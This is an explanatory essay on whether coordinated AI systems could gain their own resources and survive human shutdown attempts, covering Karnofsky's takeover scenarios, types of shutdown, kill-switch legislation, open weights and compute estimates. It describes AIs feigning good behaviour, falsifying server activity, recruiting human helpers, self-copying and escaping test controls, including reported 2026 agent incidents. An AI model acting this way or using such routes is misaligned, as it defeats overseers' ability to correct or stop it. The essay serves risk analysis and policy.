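# How AI systems acting together against humans could gain their own resources and survive attempts to shut them down

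## The claim and its premises

People who hear that artificial intelligence (AI) might overpower humanity often reply that the machines run on electricity, so humans can unplug them. President Trump gave a version of this reply in 2026, saying that people "always have something to stop them", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The reply is reasonable, since an AI system is software running on hardware, and the hardware's owner can switch it off.

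In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that many AI systems working together could gain their own money, computing power, property and human helpers, so that switching off the ones caught misbehaving would not stop the rest. He made the argument in an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He grants that dependence on servers "would make life harder" for such systems but does not find this very reassuring. He calls the appendix speculative and offers its scenarios as examples of how things might go, to support his claim that nobody should count on any particular way of stopping a huge, coordinated population of AIs.

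Other writers have responded more briefly to the objection that people could unplug the AI. Some doubt that people would be willing to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points to growing dependence on AI, and to people with a stake in it who would resist a shutdown, much as people keep Bitcoin and illegal websites running. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Others imagine a single system far more intelligent than any person. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a superintelligence that hides its presence and copies itself across the internet, though the paper accepts that people might still manage to disable it.

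Karnofsky's answer does without superintelligence. He told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that one can make the entire case while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. It would be enough for AIs to match the most capable people and to be very numerous. (In the same interview he disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company.)

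### Models, copies and agents

Suppose a telephone company uses AI to answer its customers. It pays a developer to use a *model*, which is a trained AI system counted as one thing however many times it is running. Training produces a file of numbers called the *weights*, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. The company might run four thousand *copies* at once, all from the same weights. Each copy is one running instance with its own task and memory, so one might handle a disputed bill while another explains how to restart a router. Ending a conversation ends one copy but does not change the model.

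A copy that can only talk is a chatbot. It becomes an *agent* when the company connects it to tools that let it look up accounts, issue refunds and send emails over many steps. An agent's abilities depend heavily on what its operator has connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes a system's access (the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection) from its permissions (what it may do there, such as run code, make payments or open accounts). A system with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or sending its weights elsewhere.

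*Compute* means either the chips that run models or the number of arithmetic operations those chips perform, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). If the telephone company's copies run on the developer's compute, the developer can stop all of them. But anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. The telephone company, or anyone else, could then run the model on their own machines, and the developer could not recall the downloaded weights.

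A *misaligned* system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The telephone company's agents would be misaligned if they had learned in training to keep the number of open complaints low and did so by deleting complaints. If a fraudster instructed them to collect card numbers, that would be misuse, because a person supplied the aim.

### What Karnofsky assumes

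Karnofsky supposes that, "for some weird reason", humans consistently design AI systems with human-like abilities in research and planning, and that these systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He leaves the question of why they would turn on humans to other essays and asks only what would happen if they did. By human-level he means that an AI, though it has no body, can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer. He means defeat literally, as an outcome in which all humans could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

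This separates his argument from the debate about how to design AI that accepts shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the version of that problem that matters for human survival, which is to build an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, doesn't try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. When told that humans could unplug a dangerous AI, people who fear AI commonly respond that an agent meeting these conditions is hard to design. The paper examines informal and formal arguments for that claim and finds that each needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

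Karnofsky assumes that the design problem has gone unsolved and that AI systems already resist humans. He then asks whether humans could stop them anyway. Someone could accept everything he says about that and still think his assumption improbable.

### The two cases

In the first case, humans create a huge population of AIs. Karnofsky considers this the default because running AI is profitable. He estimates that the company that first builds human-level AI would run hundreds of millions of copies, partly to find ways of running more and partly to make money. AI would then spread through the economy, taking part in high-level company decisions and perhaps operating cars, robots and military drones.

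These systems are assumed to be hostile, but they mostly behave well while their numbers and role grow. An AI working for a telephone company, for example, would keep helping customers politely with their bills. People occasionally catch an AI stealing, lying or exploiting a security hole, but the world keeps using AI. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a civil war, when a rebellious population mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until it sees a real chance of winning together.

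Numbers alone would not protect the AIs. Most servers stand in a few concentrated areas, and if the plan became obvious, humans could attack those areas or shut them down. The AIs therefore need property where they can safely run servers and factories, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests several ways to get one:

- Human allies, won over by deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, could rent servers and buy property in their own names.
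- AIs that run on a company's servers could falsify what the company sees, so that the machines appear to be busy with its work.
- AIs that already operate weapons could defend a piece of territory, or strike a deal with a government to help them do so.

The AIs would use such a base to earn money, build and recruit until AIs elsewhere could openly side with them. Humans could still shut down any AIs they noticed doing this, but might then struggle to get any value from their own servers and robots while the AIs at the base kept growing.

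In the second case, humans move slowly and confine human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's compute. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways more dangerous than the first case. Anyone who can buy or rent a lot of compute can use it to run many AIs, whose earnings and research lead to more AIs, and few other AIs compete for the server space. He describes the remaining hardware as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman.

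One system might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself. It might then recruit a few people, make money and rent more servers, until its helpers were running a huge number of AIs. From outside, this could look like some people renting machines for a trading business. In this case, any single AI that can find enough security holes to get loose is a danger, and Karnofsky believed in 2022 that such holes were widespread.

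### Where the argument comes from

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces the worry about machines taking control to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing cited the novel in the one piece where he raised that possibility.

The argument about resources and shutdown owes most to Steve Omohundro, who presented *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference on general AI in 2008. His example in that paper, and in the *AGI-08 Talk* that summarised it, is a chess-playing robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains what follows from the prospect of unplugging the robot, which Omohundro calls roboticists' common answer to nervous onlookers. The robot ranks possible futures by how many games it wins in them and chooses the actions with the best expected result. It plays no games in a future where somebody has unplugged it, so that future ranks very low. Preventing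 the unplugging therefore becomes a subgoal, although nobody programmed it in.

The same reasoning applies to resources, because more compute improves play and money buys chess books and tutors. It also applies to copying, because damage is usually local and a system with copies in different places loses less when it loses one.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he extends the argument to almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off, and to companies and committees as well as machines. He does not think the drives make disaster inevitable. He proposes building systems with cooperative goals and governing them with laws and enforcement, as societies do with people.

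Omohundro reasons about one system with a fixed goal, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers how training selects among many. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he notes that training keeps whatever performs well, and that a system which seeks influence has good reason to perform well because that is how it gains influence. Training could therefore keep such systems along with those that do as intended. Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen.

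Early on, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look as innocuous as possible. Efforts to find and remove them would come to rely on AI, and so would face the same problem. Then, in a period of strain such as a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. Humans would be left with systems they "can probably not get rid of". Karnofsky cites this essay as a more detailed treatment of his first case.

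Omohundro and Christiano had already argued for the motive that Karnofsky only supposes. Omohundro also anticipated the dispersed copies in Karnofsky's story, and Christiano anticipated the long period of good behaviour.

### The six premises

Karnofsky does not number the steps of his argument. Taken apart, it has six:

1. **Copies can be very numerous.** Enough compute exists, or will exist, to run human-level AI in numbers comparable to the human workforce.
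2. **Many of them act together, including those that humans rely on for defence.** Acting together, or *coordination*, means that copies adjust their actions to one another so as to reach a shared result. Four thousand agents that each delete complaints out of the same habit are not coordinating.
3. **They gain resources that humans cannot withdraw.** An AI system's *own resources* are money, compute, accounts, property or helpers that it can use and that its developer or operator cannot take back. The telephone company's refund budget does not count, because the company can cancel it at any time.
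4. **Some copies survive every removal effort.** A *full shutdown* means stopping every copy of a system and preventing anyone, or any other system, from starting it again. The premise is that no attempt at this succeeds.
5. **At least one sizeable site is safe from attack.** Such a *protected base* may be hidden, defended or simply too costly to attack.
6. **From there they outgrow human opposition.** The AIs at the base add money, machines and allies faster than humans can assemble the means to stop them.

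The third and fourth premises are the direct reply to the objection that humans could unplug the systems. If both hold, shutting down the systems caught misbehaving leaves others running with their own resources. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop a system that can move to other machines faster than humans can detect it and order a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. It studies whether US authorities could cut power to an escaped system, and covers only systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere.

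This kind of survival could already amount to *loss of control*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would not yet mean the defeat of humanity, since copies might persist for years on scattered machines without ever controlling a large site. The step from there to an AI takeover depends on the fifth and sixth premises.

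Karnofsky's first case needs all six premises, but not equally. Humans make the first true by building the population of AIs. The case depends most on the second, because AIs that stayed loyal could guard servers, trace payments and help to find a base. One objection to Karnofsky is that the AIs of rival companies and governments would hold one another in check. He replies that this doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and will coordinate against them, because the outcome then depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. The fourth premise hardly matters at first, while the AIs survive by doing their jobs, but it matters if humans discover the plan before a base exists.

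In the second case, the first premise is that one escaped system can reach enough compute to make many copies of itself. The second premise requires less than before, since those copies must work together but the AIs that humans use for defence need not change sides. The argument depends on the third and fourth premises from the first day, because a handful of copies on hacked or rented servers is too few to be protected by numbers and has no employer who would miss its work. Karnofsky's sketch of this case stops once human helpers are running a huge number of AIs, so it still needs the fifth and sixth premises to end in humanity's defeat.

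## What a shutdown has to reach

Suppose one of the telephone company's agents starts sending refund money to an account that nobody recognises, and a manager tells her staff to shut it down. She might mean stopping the running agent, cutting off its access to the payment system, disabling the model behind it or turning off the machines it runs on. Karnofsky's fourth premise, that some copies survive every removal effort, is easy to satisfy if people shut down only the running agent, but much harder if they can also reach its access, the model and the machines.

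### Five kinds of shutdown

The times below are rough, and they assume that the people in charge are willing to act.

| Action | Who can take it | How fast | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one running copy | Whoever operates it | Seconds, once they know which copy | All other copies, the weights, and anything the copy has already set going elsewhere |
| Revoke an account or key | Whoever issued it, such as a bank or cloud company | Seconds to hours | The copy itself, and any accounts that nobody has linked to it |
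| Withdraw the model from service | The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes to days, most of it spent deciding | The stored weights, and copies on machines outside their control |
| Delete every set of weights | Everyone who holds one | Minutes per set, but finding them all could take any length of time | Sets that nobody found |
| Disable the hardware | Its owner, the electricity supplier or a government | Minutes at a known site | Copies at other sites, and weights on backup drives |

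After one copy of an AI system is shut down, the operator can still start another from the same weights at once. If someone saved the first copy's memory, the new one can pick up the task where the old one stopped.

Revoking access is quick, but it closes only the routes that people know about. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that activity by AI agents caused an outage in an internal service at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 4 July 2026. OpenAI revoked the credentials involved, deleted messages that the agents had left for one another and repaired the fault they had exploited. Later that month, by OpenAI's own account, models in an internal test got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI asked for the revocation of credentials that its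 agents had used, it learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack. Willison writes that OpenAI discovered only then that its own models were responsible. Someone can therefore revoke a credential without knowing whose agent is using it, and without the agent's operator finding out.

Most politicians seem to mean withdrawal from service when they talk about a "kill switch". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use, cut off users' access, stop running the model and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

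A company that received such an order would also have to preserve the weights, which makes sense because investigators need them to find out what went wrong. But this means the bill's strongest measure is not a full shutdown as defined earlier, because anyone with access to the preserved weights could restart the model. Deleting the weights would prevent that only if the developer knew of every copy, and it would also destroy the evidence.

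People can disable hardware without understanding what the software is doing. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready various controls on AI were for use. They gave the top rating, meaning no technological hurdles, to monitoring and restricting AI at the data-centre level, including with switches that turn off the chips. They gave the lowest rating to restrictions built into the chips themselves and to control of consumer hardware such as gaming computers. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a dangerous system that runs only in data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down one that has spread across personal computers, and the emergency measures that might help are drastic.

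### One bad copy among 100,000

Suppose the telephone company's developer runs 100,000 copies of the model for all its customers. One copy has been moving money, and nobody has noticed anything wrong with the other 99,999.

All the copies run from the same weights, so they share any tendency that training left in the model. But a copy's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools, what it has read and chance, since models usually pick their next words partly at random. If one copy is caught stealing money, a fraudster may have planted an instruction in an email it read. Or the model may tend to move money in some unusual situation that the other copies have not met. The worst explanation is that the model steals whenever it is likely to get away with it, and that this copy misjudged its chances. Karnofsky's first case is about AIs of this last kind.

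If one copy of an AI system steals, the good conduct of the other copies does little to show that they lack the same fault. Suppose 100,000 copies all have a fault that gives each one an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing on a given day. The chance that exactly one copy steals that day is about 37 percent, roughly the same as the chance that none does.

Engineers can learn more by rerunning the incident. They give fresh copies the same instructions, messages and tools in a sealed test environment, and count how many move the money. If the thefts stop when they remove one suspicious email, that email was probably the cause (though the other copies may be just as easy to fool). Finding no thefts is weaker evidence, because after 300 reruns without one, the true rate in that situation could still be as high as 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, or a thousand out of 100,000 copies.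 Reruns also reveal little about a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

Meanwhile the developer has to do something about the copies that are still running.

Stopping only the copy that stole causes almost no disruption, and it is the right decision if the cause was local. If the fault is in the weights, the other 99,999 copies share it and keep working. People in Karnofsky's first case make this mistake repeatedly, though each decision may look sensible at the time.

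If the copies share a fault, stopping all of them protects against it, at least where the developer has control. If the cause was local, the developer has cut off every customer because of one email, and for a widely used model the economic cost could be very large. A few such false alarms would make the next shutdown harder to order.

Stopping nothing is sometimes reasonable for an hour or two. The transfer might turn out to be a legitimate refund, or investigators might want to see where the money goes. If they have misjudged the situation, the agent uses the time to move more money or open accounts they don't know about.

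A simple rule for choosing between the first two options is to compare expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is shared and will do serious harm before engineers find it, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of stopping all the copies. The developer should stop them all when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of $10 million for a day's pause and $1 billion for the harm, that means stopping them all whenever *p* is above 1 percent. If the possible harm is a permanent loss of control, *L* is so large that even a tiny *p* justifies stopping everything. This makes the decision uncomfortable, because a developer following the rule with one suspicious incident a week would shut down every week, at a cost of $520 million a year.

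No company is likely to keep that up, so cheaper measures help. The U.S. House of Representatives bill mentions several, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to an earlier version. In the example, the developer could remove the payment tools from all 100,000 copies but let them keep answering billing questions. That would prevent further refund thefts at a small fraction of the cost. Moving customers to an earlier version is less certain to work, because that version may have learned the same fault from the same training data.

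### What the law has counted as a full shutdown

In 2024 California came close to requiring that developers be able to stop their most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as ending the model's training and stopping the model and all its derivatives from running where the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

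The wording about control was partly a response to critics. As Brookings recounts in *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), an amendment that June limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but did not add the same limit to the phrase "a covered model". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li then objected that the kill switch would end open-source AI, since developers cannot control a model once they have released it. The final amendments added the limit to the model itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

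The drafters probably could not have avoided this limit, because a duty to be able to stop every copy everywhere amounts to a ban on publishing weights. But the limit excludes the copies that matter most in Karnofsky's second case. The California Legislature foresaw that weights might get out, and listed their theft or "escape" among the incidents a developer would have to report within 72 hours. Even so, a developer whose model had escaped could have filed its report on time and carried out a full shutdown, as the bill defined it, by stopping every copy on its own servers while the escaped copy kept running.

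The definition also did not require anyone to prevent a restart. The model had to stop running, but its weights could stay in storage. The bill left the decision to shut a model down largely to the developer, who had to describe in advance the conditions for doing so. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction but could not have ordered a shutdown directly.

One provision went further and would have required companies that operated large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, whoever had developed them. This could have reached an escaped copy, but the duty applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which meant tens of thousands of the best AI chips of the time. It also applied only when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A system that had rented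 a few servers would have used far too little compute for the duty to apply.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force in 2026, provides for reports to the state on critical safety incidents and on catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than SB 53 by allowing the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the provider cannot retrieve weights that other people have already downloaded or stolen.

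After the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the kill switch he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations that followed in November add emergency shutdown authority and verified protocols for shutting models down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The state could use this authority when a company refused to contain a system itself (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*). The recommendations need legislation to take effect. They would change who can order a shutdown, but an order to the developer would still work only on copies that the developer can reach.

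Lieu's bill, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, is not law either, and its definitions leave gaps. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably not be covered unless the Secretary revised the definition, as the bill allows. The bill also counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test, so lawyers could argue over whether that break-in would have counted. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains more generally that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

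### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up three of the five kinds of shutdown. It can take down its own download page and stop its own service, but it cannot stop the copies other people are running, delete their files or turn off their machines. If researchers later find a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but it cannot force them to.

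A developer also cannot count on safeguards it trained into the model. Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Even if a developer had trained its model to accept shutdown every time, somebody else could train that out.

Researchers have proposed technical remedies, such as models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. Barnett and colleagues gave both the lowest readiness rating, which they reserve for ideas without working prototypes. They recommend limiting the release of high-risk models instead, because once the weights are public, it is very difficult to prevent their use. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to make the important decision about shutdown before release, when they know least about how the model will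 behave when other people use it.

Most copies of an open-weight model will do ordinary work for people who could stop them at any time. Open weights do not make a model misaligned or its users dangerous, and wide access has benefits that a recall would destroy. A shutdown becomes difficult when a copy has no responsible operator. Someone then has to find its machine or cut off its accounts, and repeat this for every further copy.

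### Agents made of text

So far the thing to shut down has been a model, identified by its weights. Some agents are harder to identify. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, connects a model to tools and keeps it working on long tasks. OpenClaw agents are distinguished from one another by a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes or roughly 8,000 words in total, that describe each agent's personality and aims. The intelligence comes from a model that usually runs on another company's servers, and the agent's owner can replace that model.

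Such an agent can copy itself without accessing any weights. An employee of the telephone company might ask her agent to set up a second one on a rented server. The agent copies its files there and starts the program, so there are now two agents with the same character and aims. This is harmless while she keeps track of them. If she stops paying attention and the second agent sets up a third without asking, it has become a "personality self-replicator", an agent that spreads by copying the text that defines it.

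One reason to take this seriously is that the text files are so small. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the weights would take more than nine days to send and the text a small fraction of a second. Companies can guard a terabyte file and watch for large transfers, but nobody can watch for every 50-kilobyte text file. Agents can also edit their own files, so natural selection may favor versions that copy themselves more often or attract less attention, even if nobody intended them to spread.

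These agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, and they are less dangerous than a model that escapes with its own weights. A model capable of that would be advanced enough to make a takeover a real risk, whereas copying a few text files takes very little skill. The agents are more like computer viruses, which waste people's money and time without threatening civilisation. The likely harms are fraud, spam and wasted compute. Stopping the agents may not be very hard, because they depend on other people's services for a server to run on, a model to call and a way to pay for both. Early in 2026, only the most capable models could keep an agent going for long, and many attempts to make agents cover their own costs failed.

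That dependence gives defenders several places to act. A hosting company can close the server, a model provider can refuse the agent's requests and a payment company can freeze its money. Closing the server works well against an agent on an ordinary commercial server, provided somebody notices the agent, but a quiet one looks much like any other small web application. A model provider's refusal stops the agent only until it finds another provider. If the agent can use an open-weight model on an unsupervised machine, it may not need a provider at all.

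These agents also make it harder to know which copies to suspect. After the thefts at the telephone company, the obvious suspects were the other 99,999 copies of the same model. But if the cause lies in an agent's text, most of those copies would not steal, and the greater concern is agents with the same text running on quite different models. Engineers could test for this by giving the text to another model and giving the original model a different text, to see which change stops the thefts. Without such a test, a developer might withdraw a sound model from all its customers while the agent moved to a competitor's model.

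It is not obvious what would count as a full shutdown here. Ending every running instance would stop the agent only temporarily, because a single saved copy of its files could bring it back. Deleting every copy would be permanent, but nobody could confirm that such small, easily hidden files were all gone. Defenders might instead try to keep every capable model from running the files, but this would require every provider to cooperate and would still not stop open-weight models. The target is also unclear, because an agent that has rewritten half of its own files may not be the same agent.

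Defenders can more realistically aim to keep the number of running instances low and the damage small, as they do with computer viruses. That work has to continue even after a successful operation. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread malicious program, and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

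## How many copies could run, and on what hardware

The importance of a few copies surviving depends partly on how many copies they could become. Karnofsky's first premise is that human-level AI could run in numbers comparable to the human workforce. We can test this premise with arithmetic more directly than the other five.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the owner of the chips can use them to run many copies. In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year, since a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds. He notes that this would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's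 working-age population.

Karnofsky adjusted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain and other biological yardsticks to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run a copy was ten times higher than his, and her central estimate of the training compute available in 2036 was ten times lower. Together, her estimates would give only about 3 million copy-years. Karnofsky still thinks his result is on the low side, because he assumes that human-level AI arrives fairly early and so doesn't need an enormous training run. If it did need one, it would arrive later, and the hardware left over from training could run even more copies.

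Anthropic used under 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Suppose such a model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for each token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. At 50 tokens a second, a copy needs 10^13 FLOP/s. The compute from a 10^26 FLOP training run could therefore run one copy for 10^13 seconds, or about 320,000 years. If training lasted three months, the same chips could run about 1.3 million copies at once for the next three months.

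That is a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and it could be lower still. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the LessWrong forum, Vladimir Nesov guesses that some Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters per token, which would cut the result to about 70,000 copy-years. Nesov also points out that Kaplan wrote of "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

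### The world's AI chips

A model can run on chips other than the ones it was trained on. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that roughly 16 million of these were running. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For its database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak. It warns that real performance can differ from these peak figures.

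An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 16 million of them could perform 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Chips running AI models spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 30 percent of that, or about 10^22 FLOP/s. This is enough to run roughly a billion copies of the 100-billion-parameter model at once. The number is so much larger than 320,000 because one training run uses a small share of the world's chips for a few months. All of them together could repeat a 10^26 FLOP run in about three hours, or about 3,000 times a year.

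A billion is too high for agents, which have to keep a long record of their task in memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) models how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The last column below scales Epoch AI's results up to all AI chips and divides by 50 tokens a second. The scaling is generous, since older chips tend to run such models less efficiently.

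| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, Blackwell chips | Copies on all AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 300 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 25 million |

The numbers drop as texts get longer because the chips have to process everything a copy has been given to read before it can write anything. They relate each token to all the tokens before it, so the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the length of the text. Agents on long tasks are closer to the lower two rows.

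These figures are for the end of 2025, and the amount of hardware has grown since. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, the numbers in the last column would be roughly three to five times as high by the end of 2026.

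So the world probably already has enough AI chips to run Karnofsky's 300 million copies, although doing so would use a large part of them. He expected the company that first built human-level AI to run hundreds of millions of copies by itself. But OpenAI, probably the largest user of compute among AI developers at the end of 2025, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Under the middle row's assumptions, those could run roughly 30 million copies if OpenAI stopped all its research and served no customers.

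Karnofsky also expected AIs to earn money and rent more hardware, which "could quickly lead to a 'population' of billions or more". But money cannot speed up the supply of hardware much in the short run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. AIs with money could outbid other customers for hardware, but most of the copies they gained would replace copies those customers would have run.

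This limit does not apply to research on using existing chips more efficiently. In one common technique, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which makes the same chips roughly 1.6 to 2 times as productive.

### Copies are not workers

Karnofsky compares his 300 million copies with the world's workforce, but a copy can be worth much more or much less than a worker.

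A copy works much faster than a person. At 50 tokens a second it writes over 2,000 words a minute, about what an ordinary typist produces in an hour, and it can work 168 hours a week. But much of that text is intermediate reasoning, and plenty of work has to wait for something outside the computer. The telephone company's agent can draft a reply in seconds, but the customer still has to find the account number. Running copies faster also means running fewer of them, because a copy running ten times as fast uses at least ten times the compute.

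A copy is less dependable on longer tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, it would finish a 40-hour task about one time in ten. Newer models do better, and where success is easy to check, the user can run ten copies on the same task and keep whichever result works.

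Trial and error is much riskier for AIs that are hiding a plan. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away on a given day, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will do so that day. A larger population would be stronger in an open conflict but would find it harder to keep the plan secret beforehand.

Copies also differ from human workers in what they remember. After a year in a job, a person knows which supplier always delivers late and which manager to ask about refunds. A new copy starts with what is in its weights and has to get everything else from notes or records. Longer records help, but they reduce the number of copies the hardware can run. As the table shows, going from 8,000 tokens of reading to 128,000 cuts that number by a factor of 40.

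Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. If ten people review a payment and each independently misses a certain kind of fraud half the time, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases, whereas ten copies of a model that cannot recognise that fraud will all miss it every time. If copies were planning against humans, adding a million more would not reveal a mistake that none of them could see, and a trap that caught one would probably catch many others.

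The first premise could still be true. On work that is mostly text and easy to check, 300 million copies might produce several times as much as 300 million people. But they might match far fewer people in a long, secret campaign where one mistake could be fatal.

### Where the copies can run

At four bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least seven to hold the weights, and processing text takes more memory. Some of the leading closed models may have over 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At the same precision, a model that size would need more than 30 H100s with very fast connections between them.

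Large models need much less hardware per copy when many copies share it. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips could write about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 when the texts are short, which is enough for 8,000 copies. The chips fetch each part of the weights from memory once and use it for hundreds of copies. A copy on its own machine needs a whole set of weights and leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused. The populations in the table are therefore possible only in data centres. If copies of a large model scattered to avoid a shutdown, far fewer could run.

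A small number of companies control most of those data centres. Five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, nearly 40 percent of those running, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Excluding any hidden data centres, two governments and perhaps a dozen companies could switch off most of the hardware that a huge population of copies would depend on.

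Training is less concentrated than this suggests. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 21,000 H100s three months at 30 percent utilisation, which is a little over 0.1 percent of the chips in operation. backslashN argues that this is a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because it may soon be possible to train a dangerous model on clusters too small to be monitored. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He thinks Anthropic's more capable Fable 5 may have needed 3×10^26 FLOP, though he also expects that newer training methods could reduce this to 10^26.

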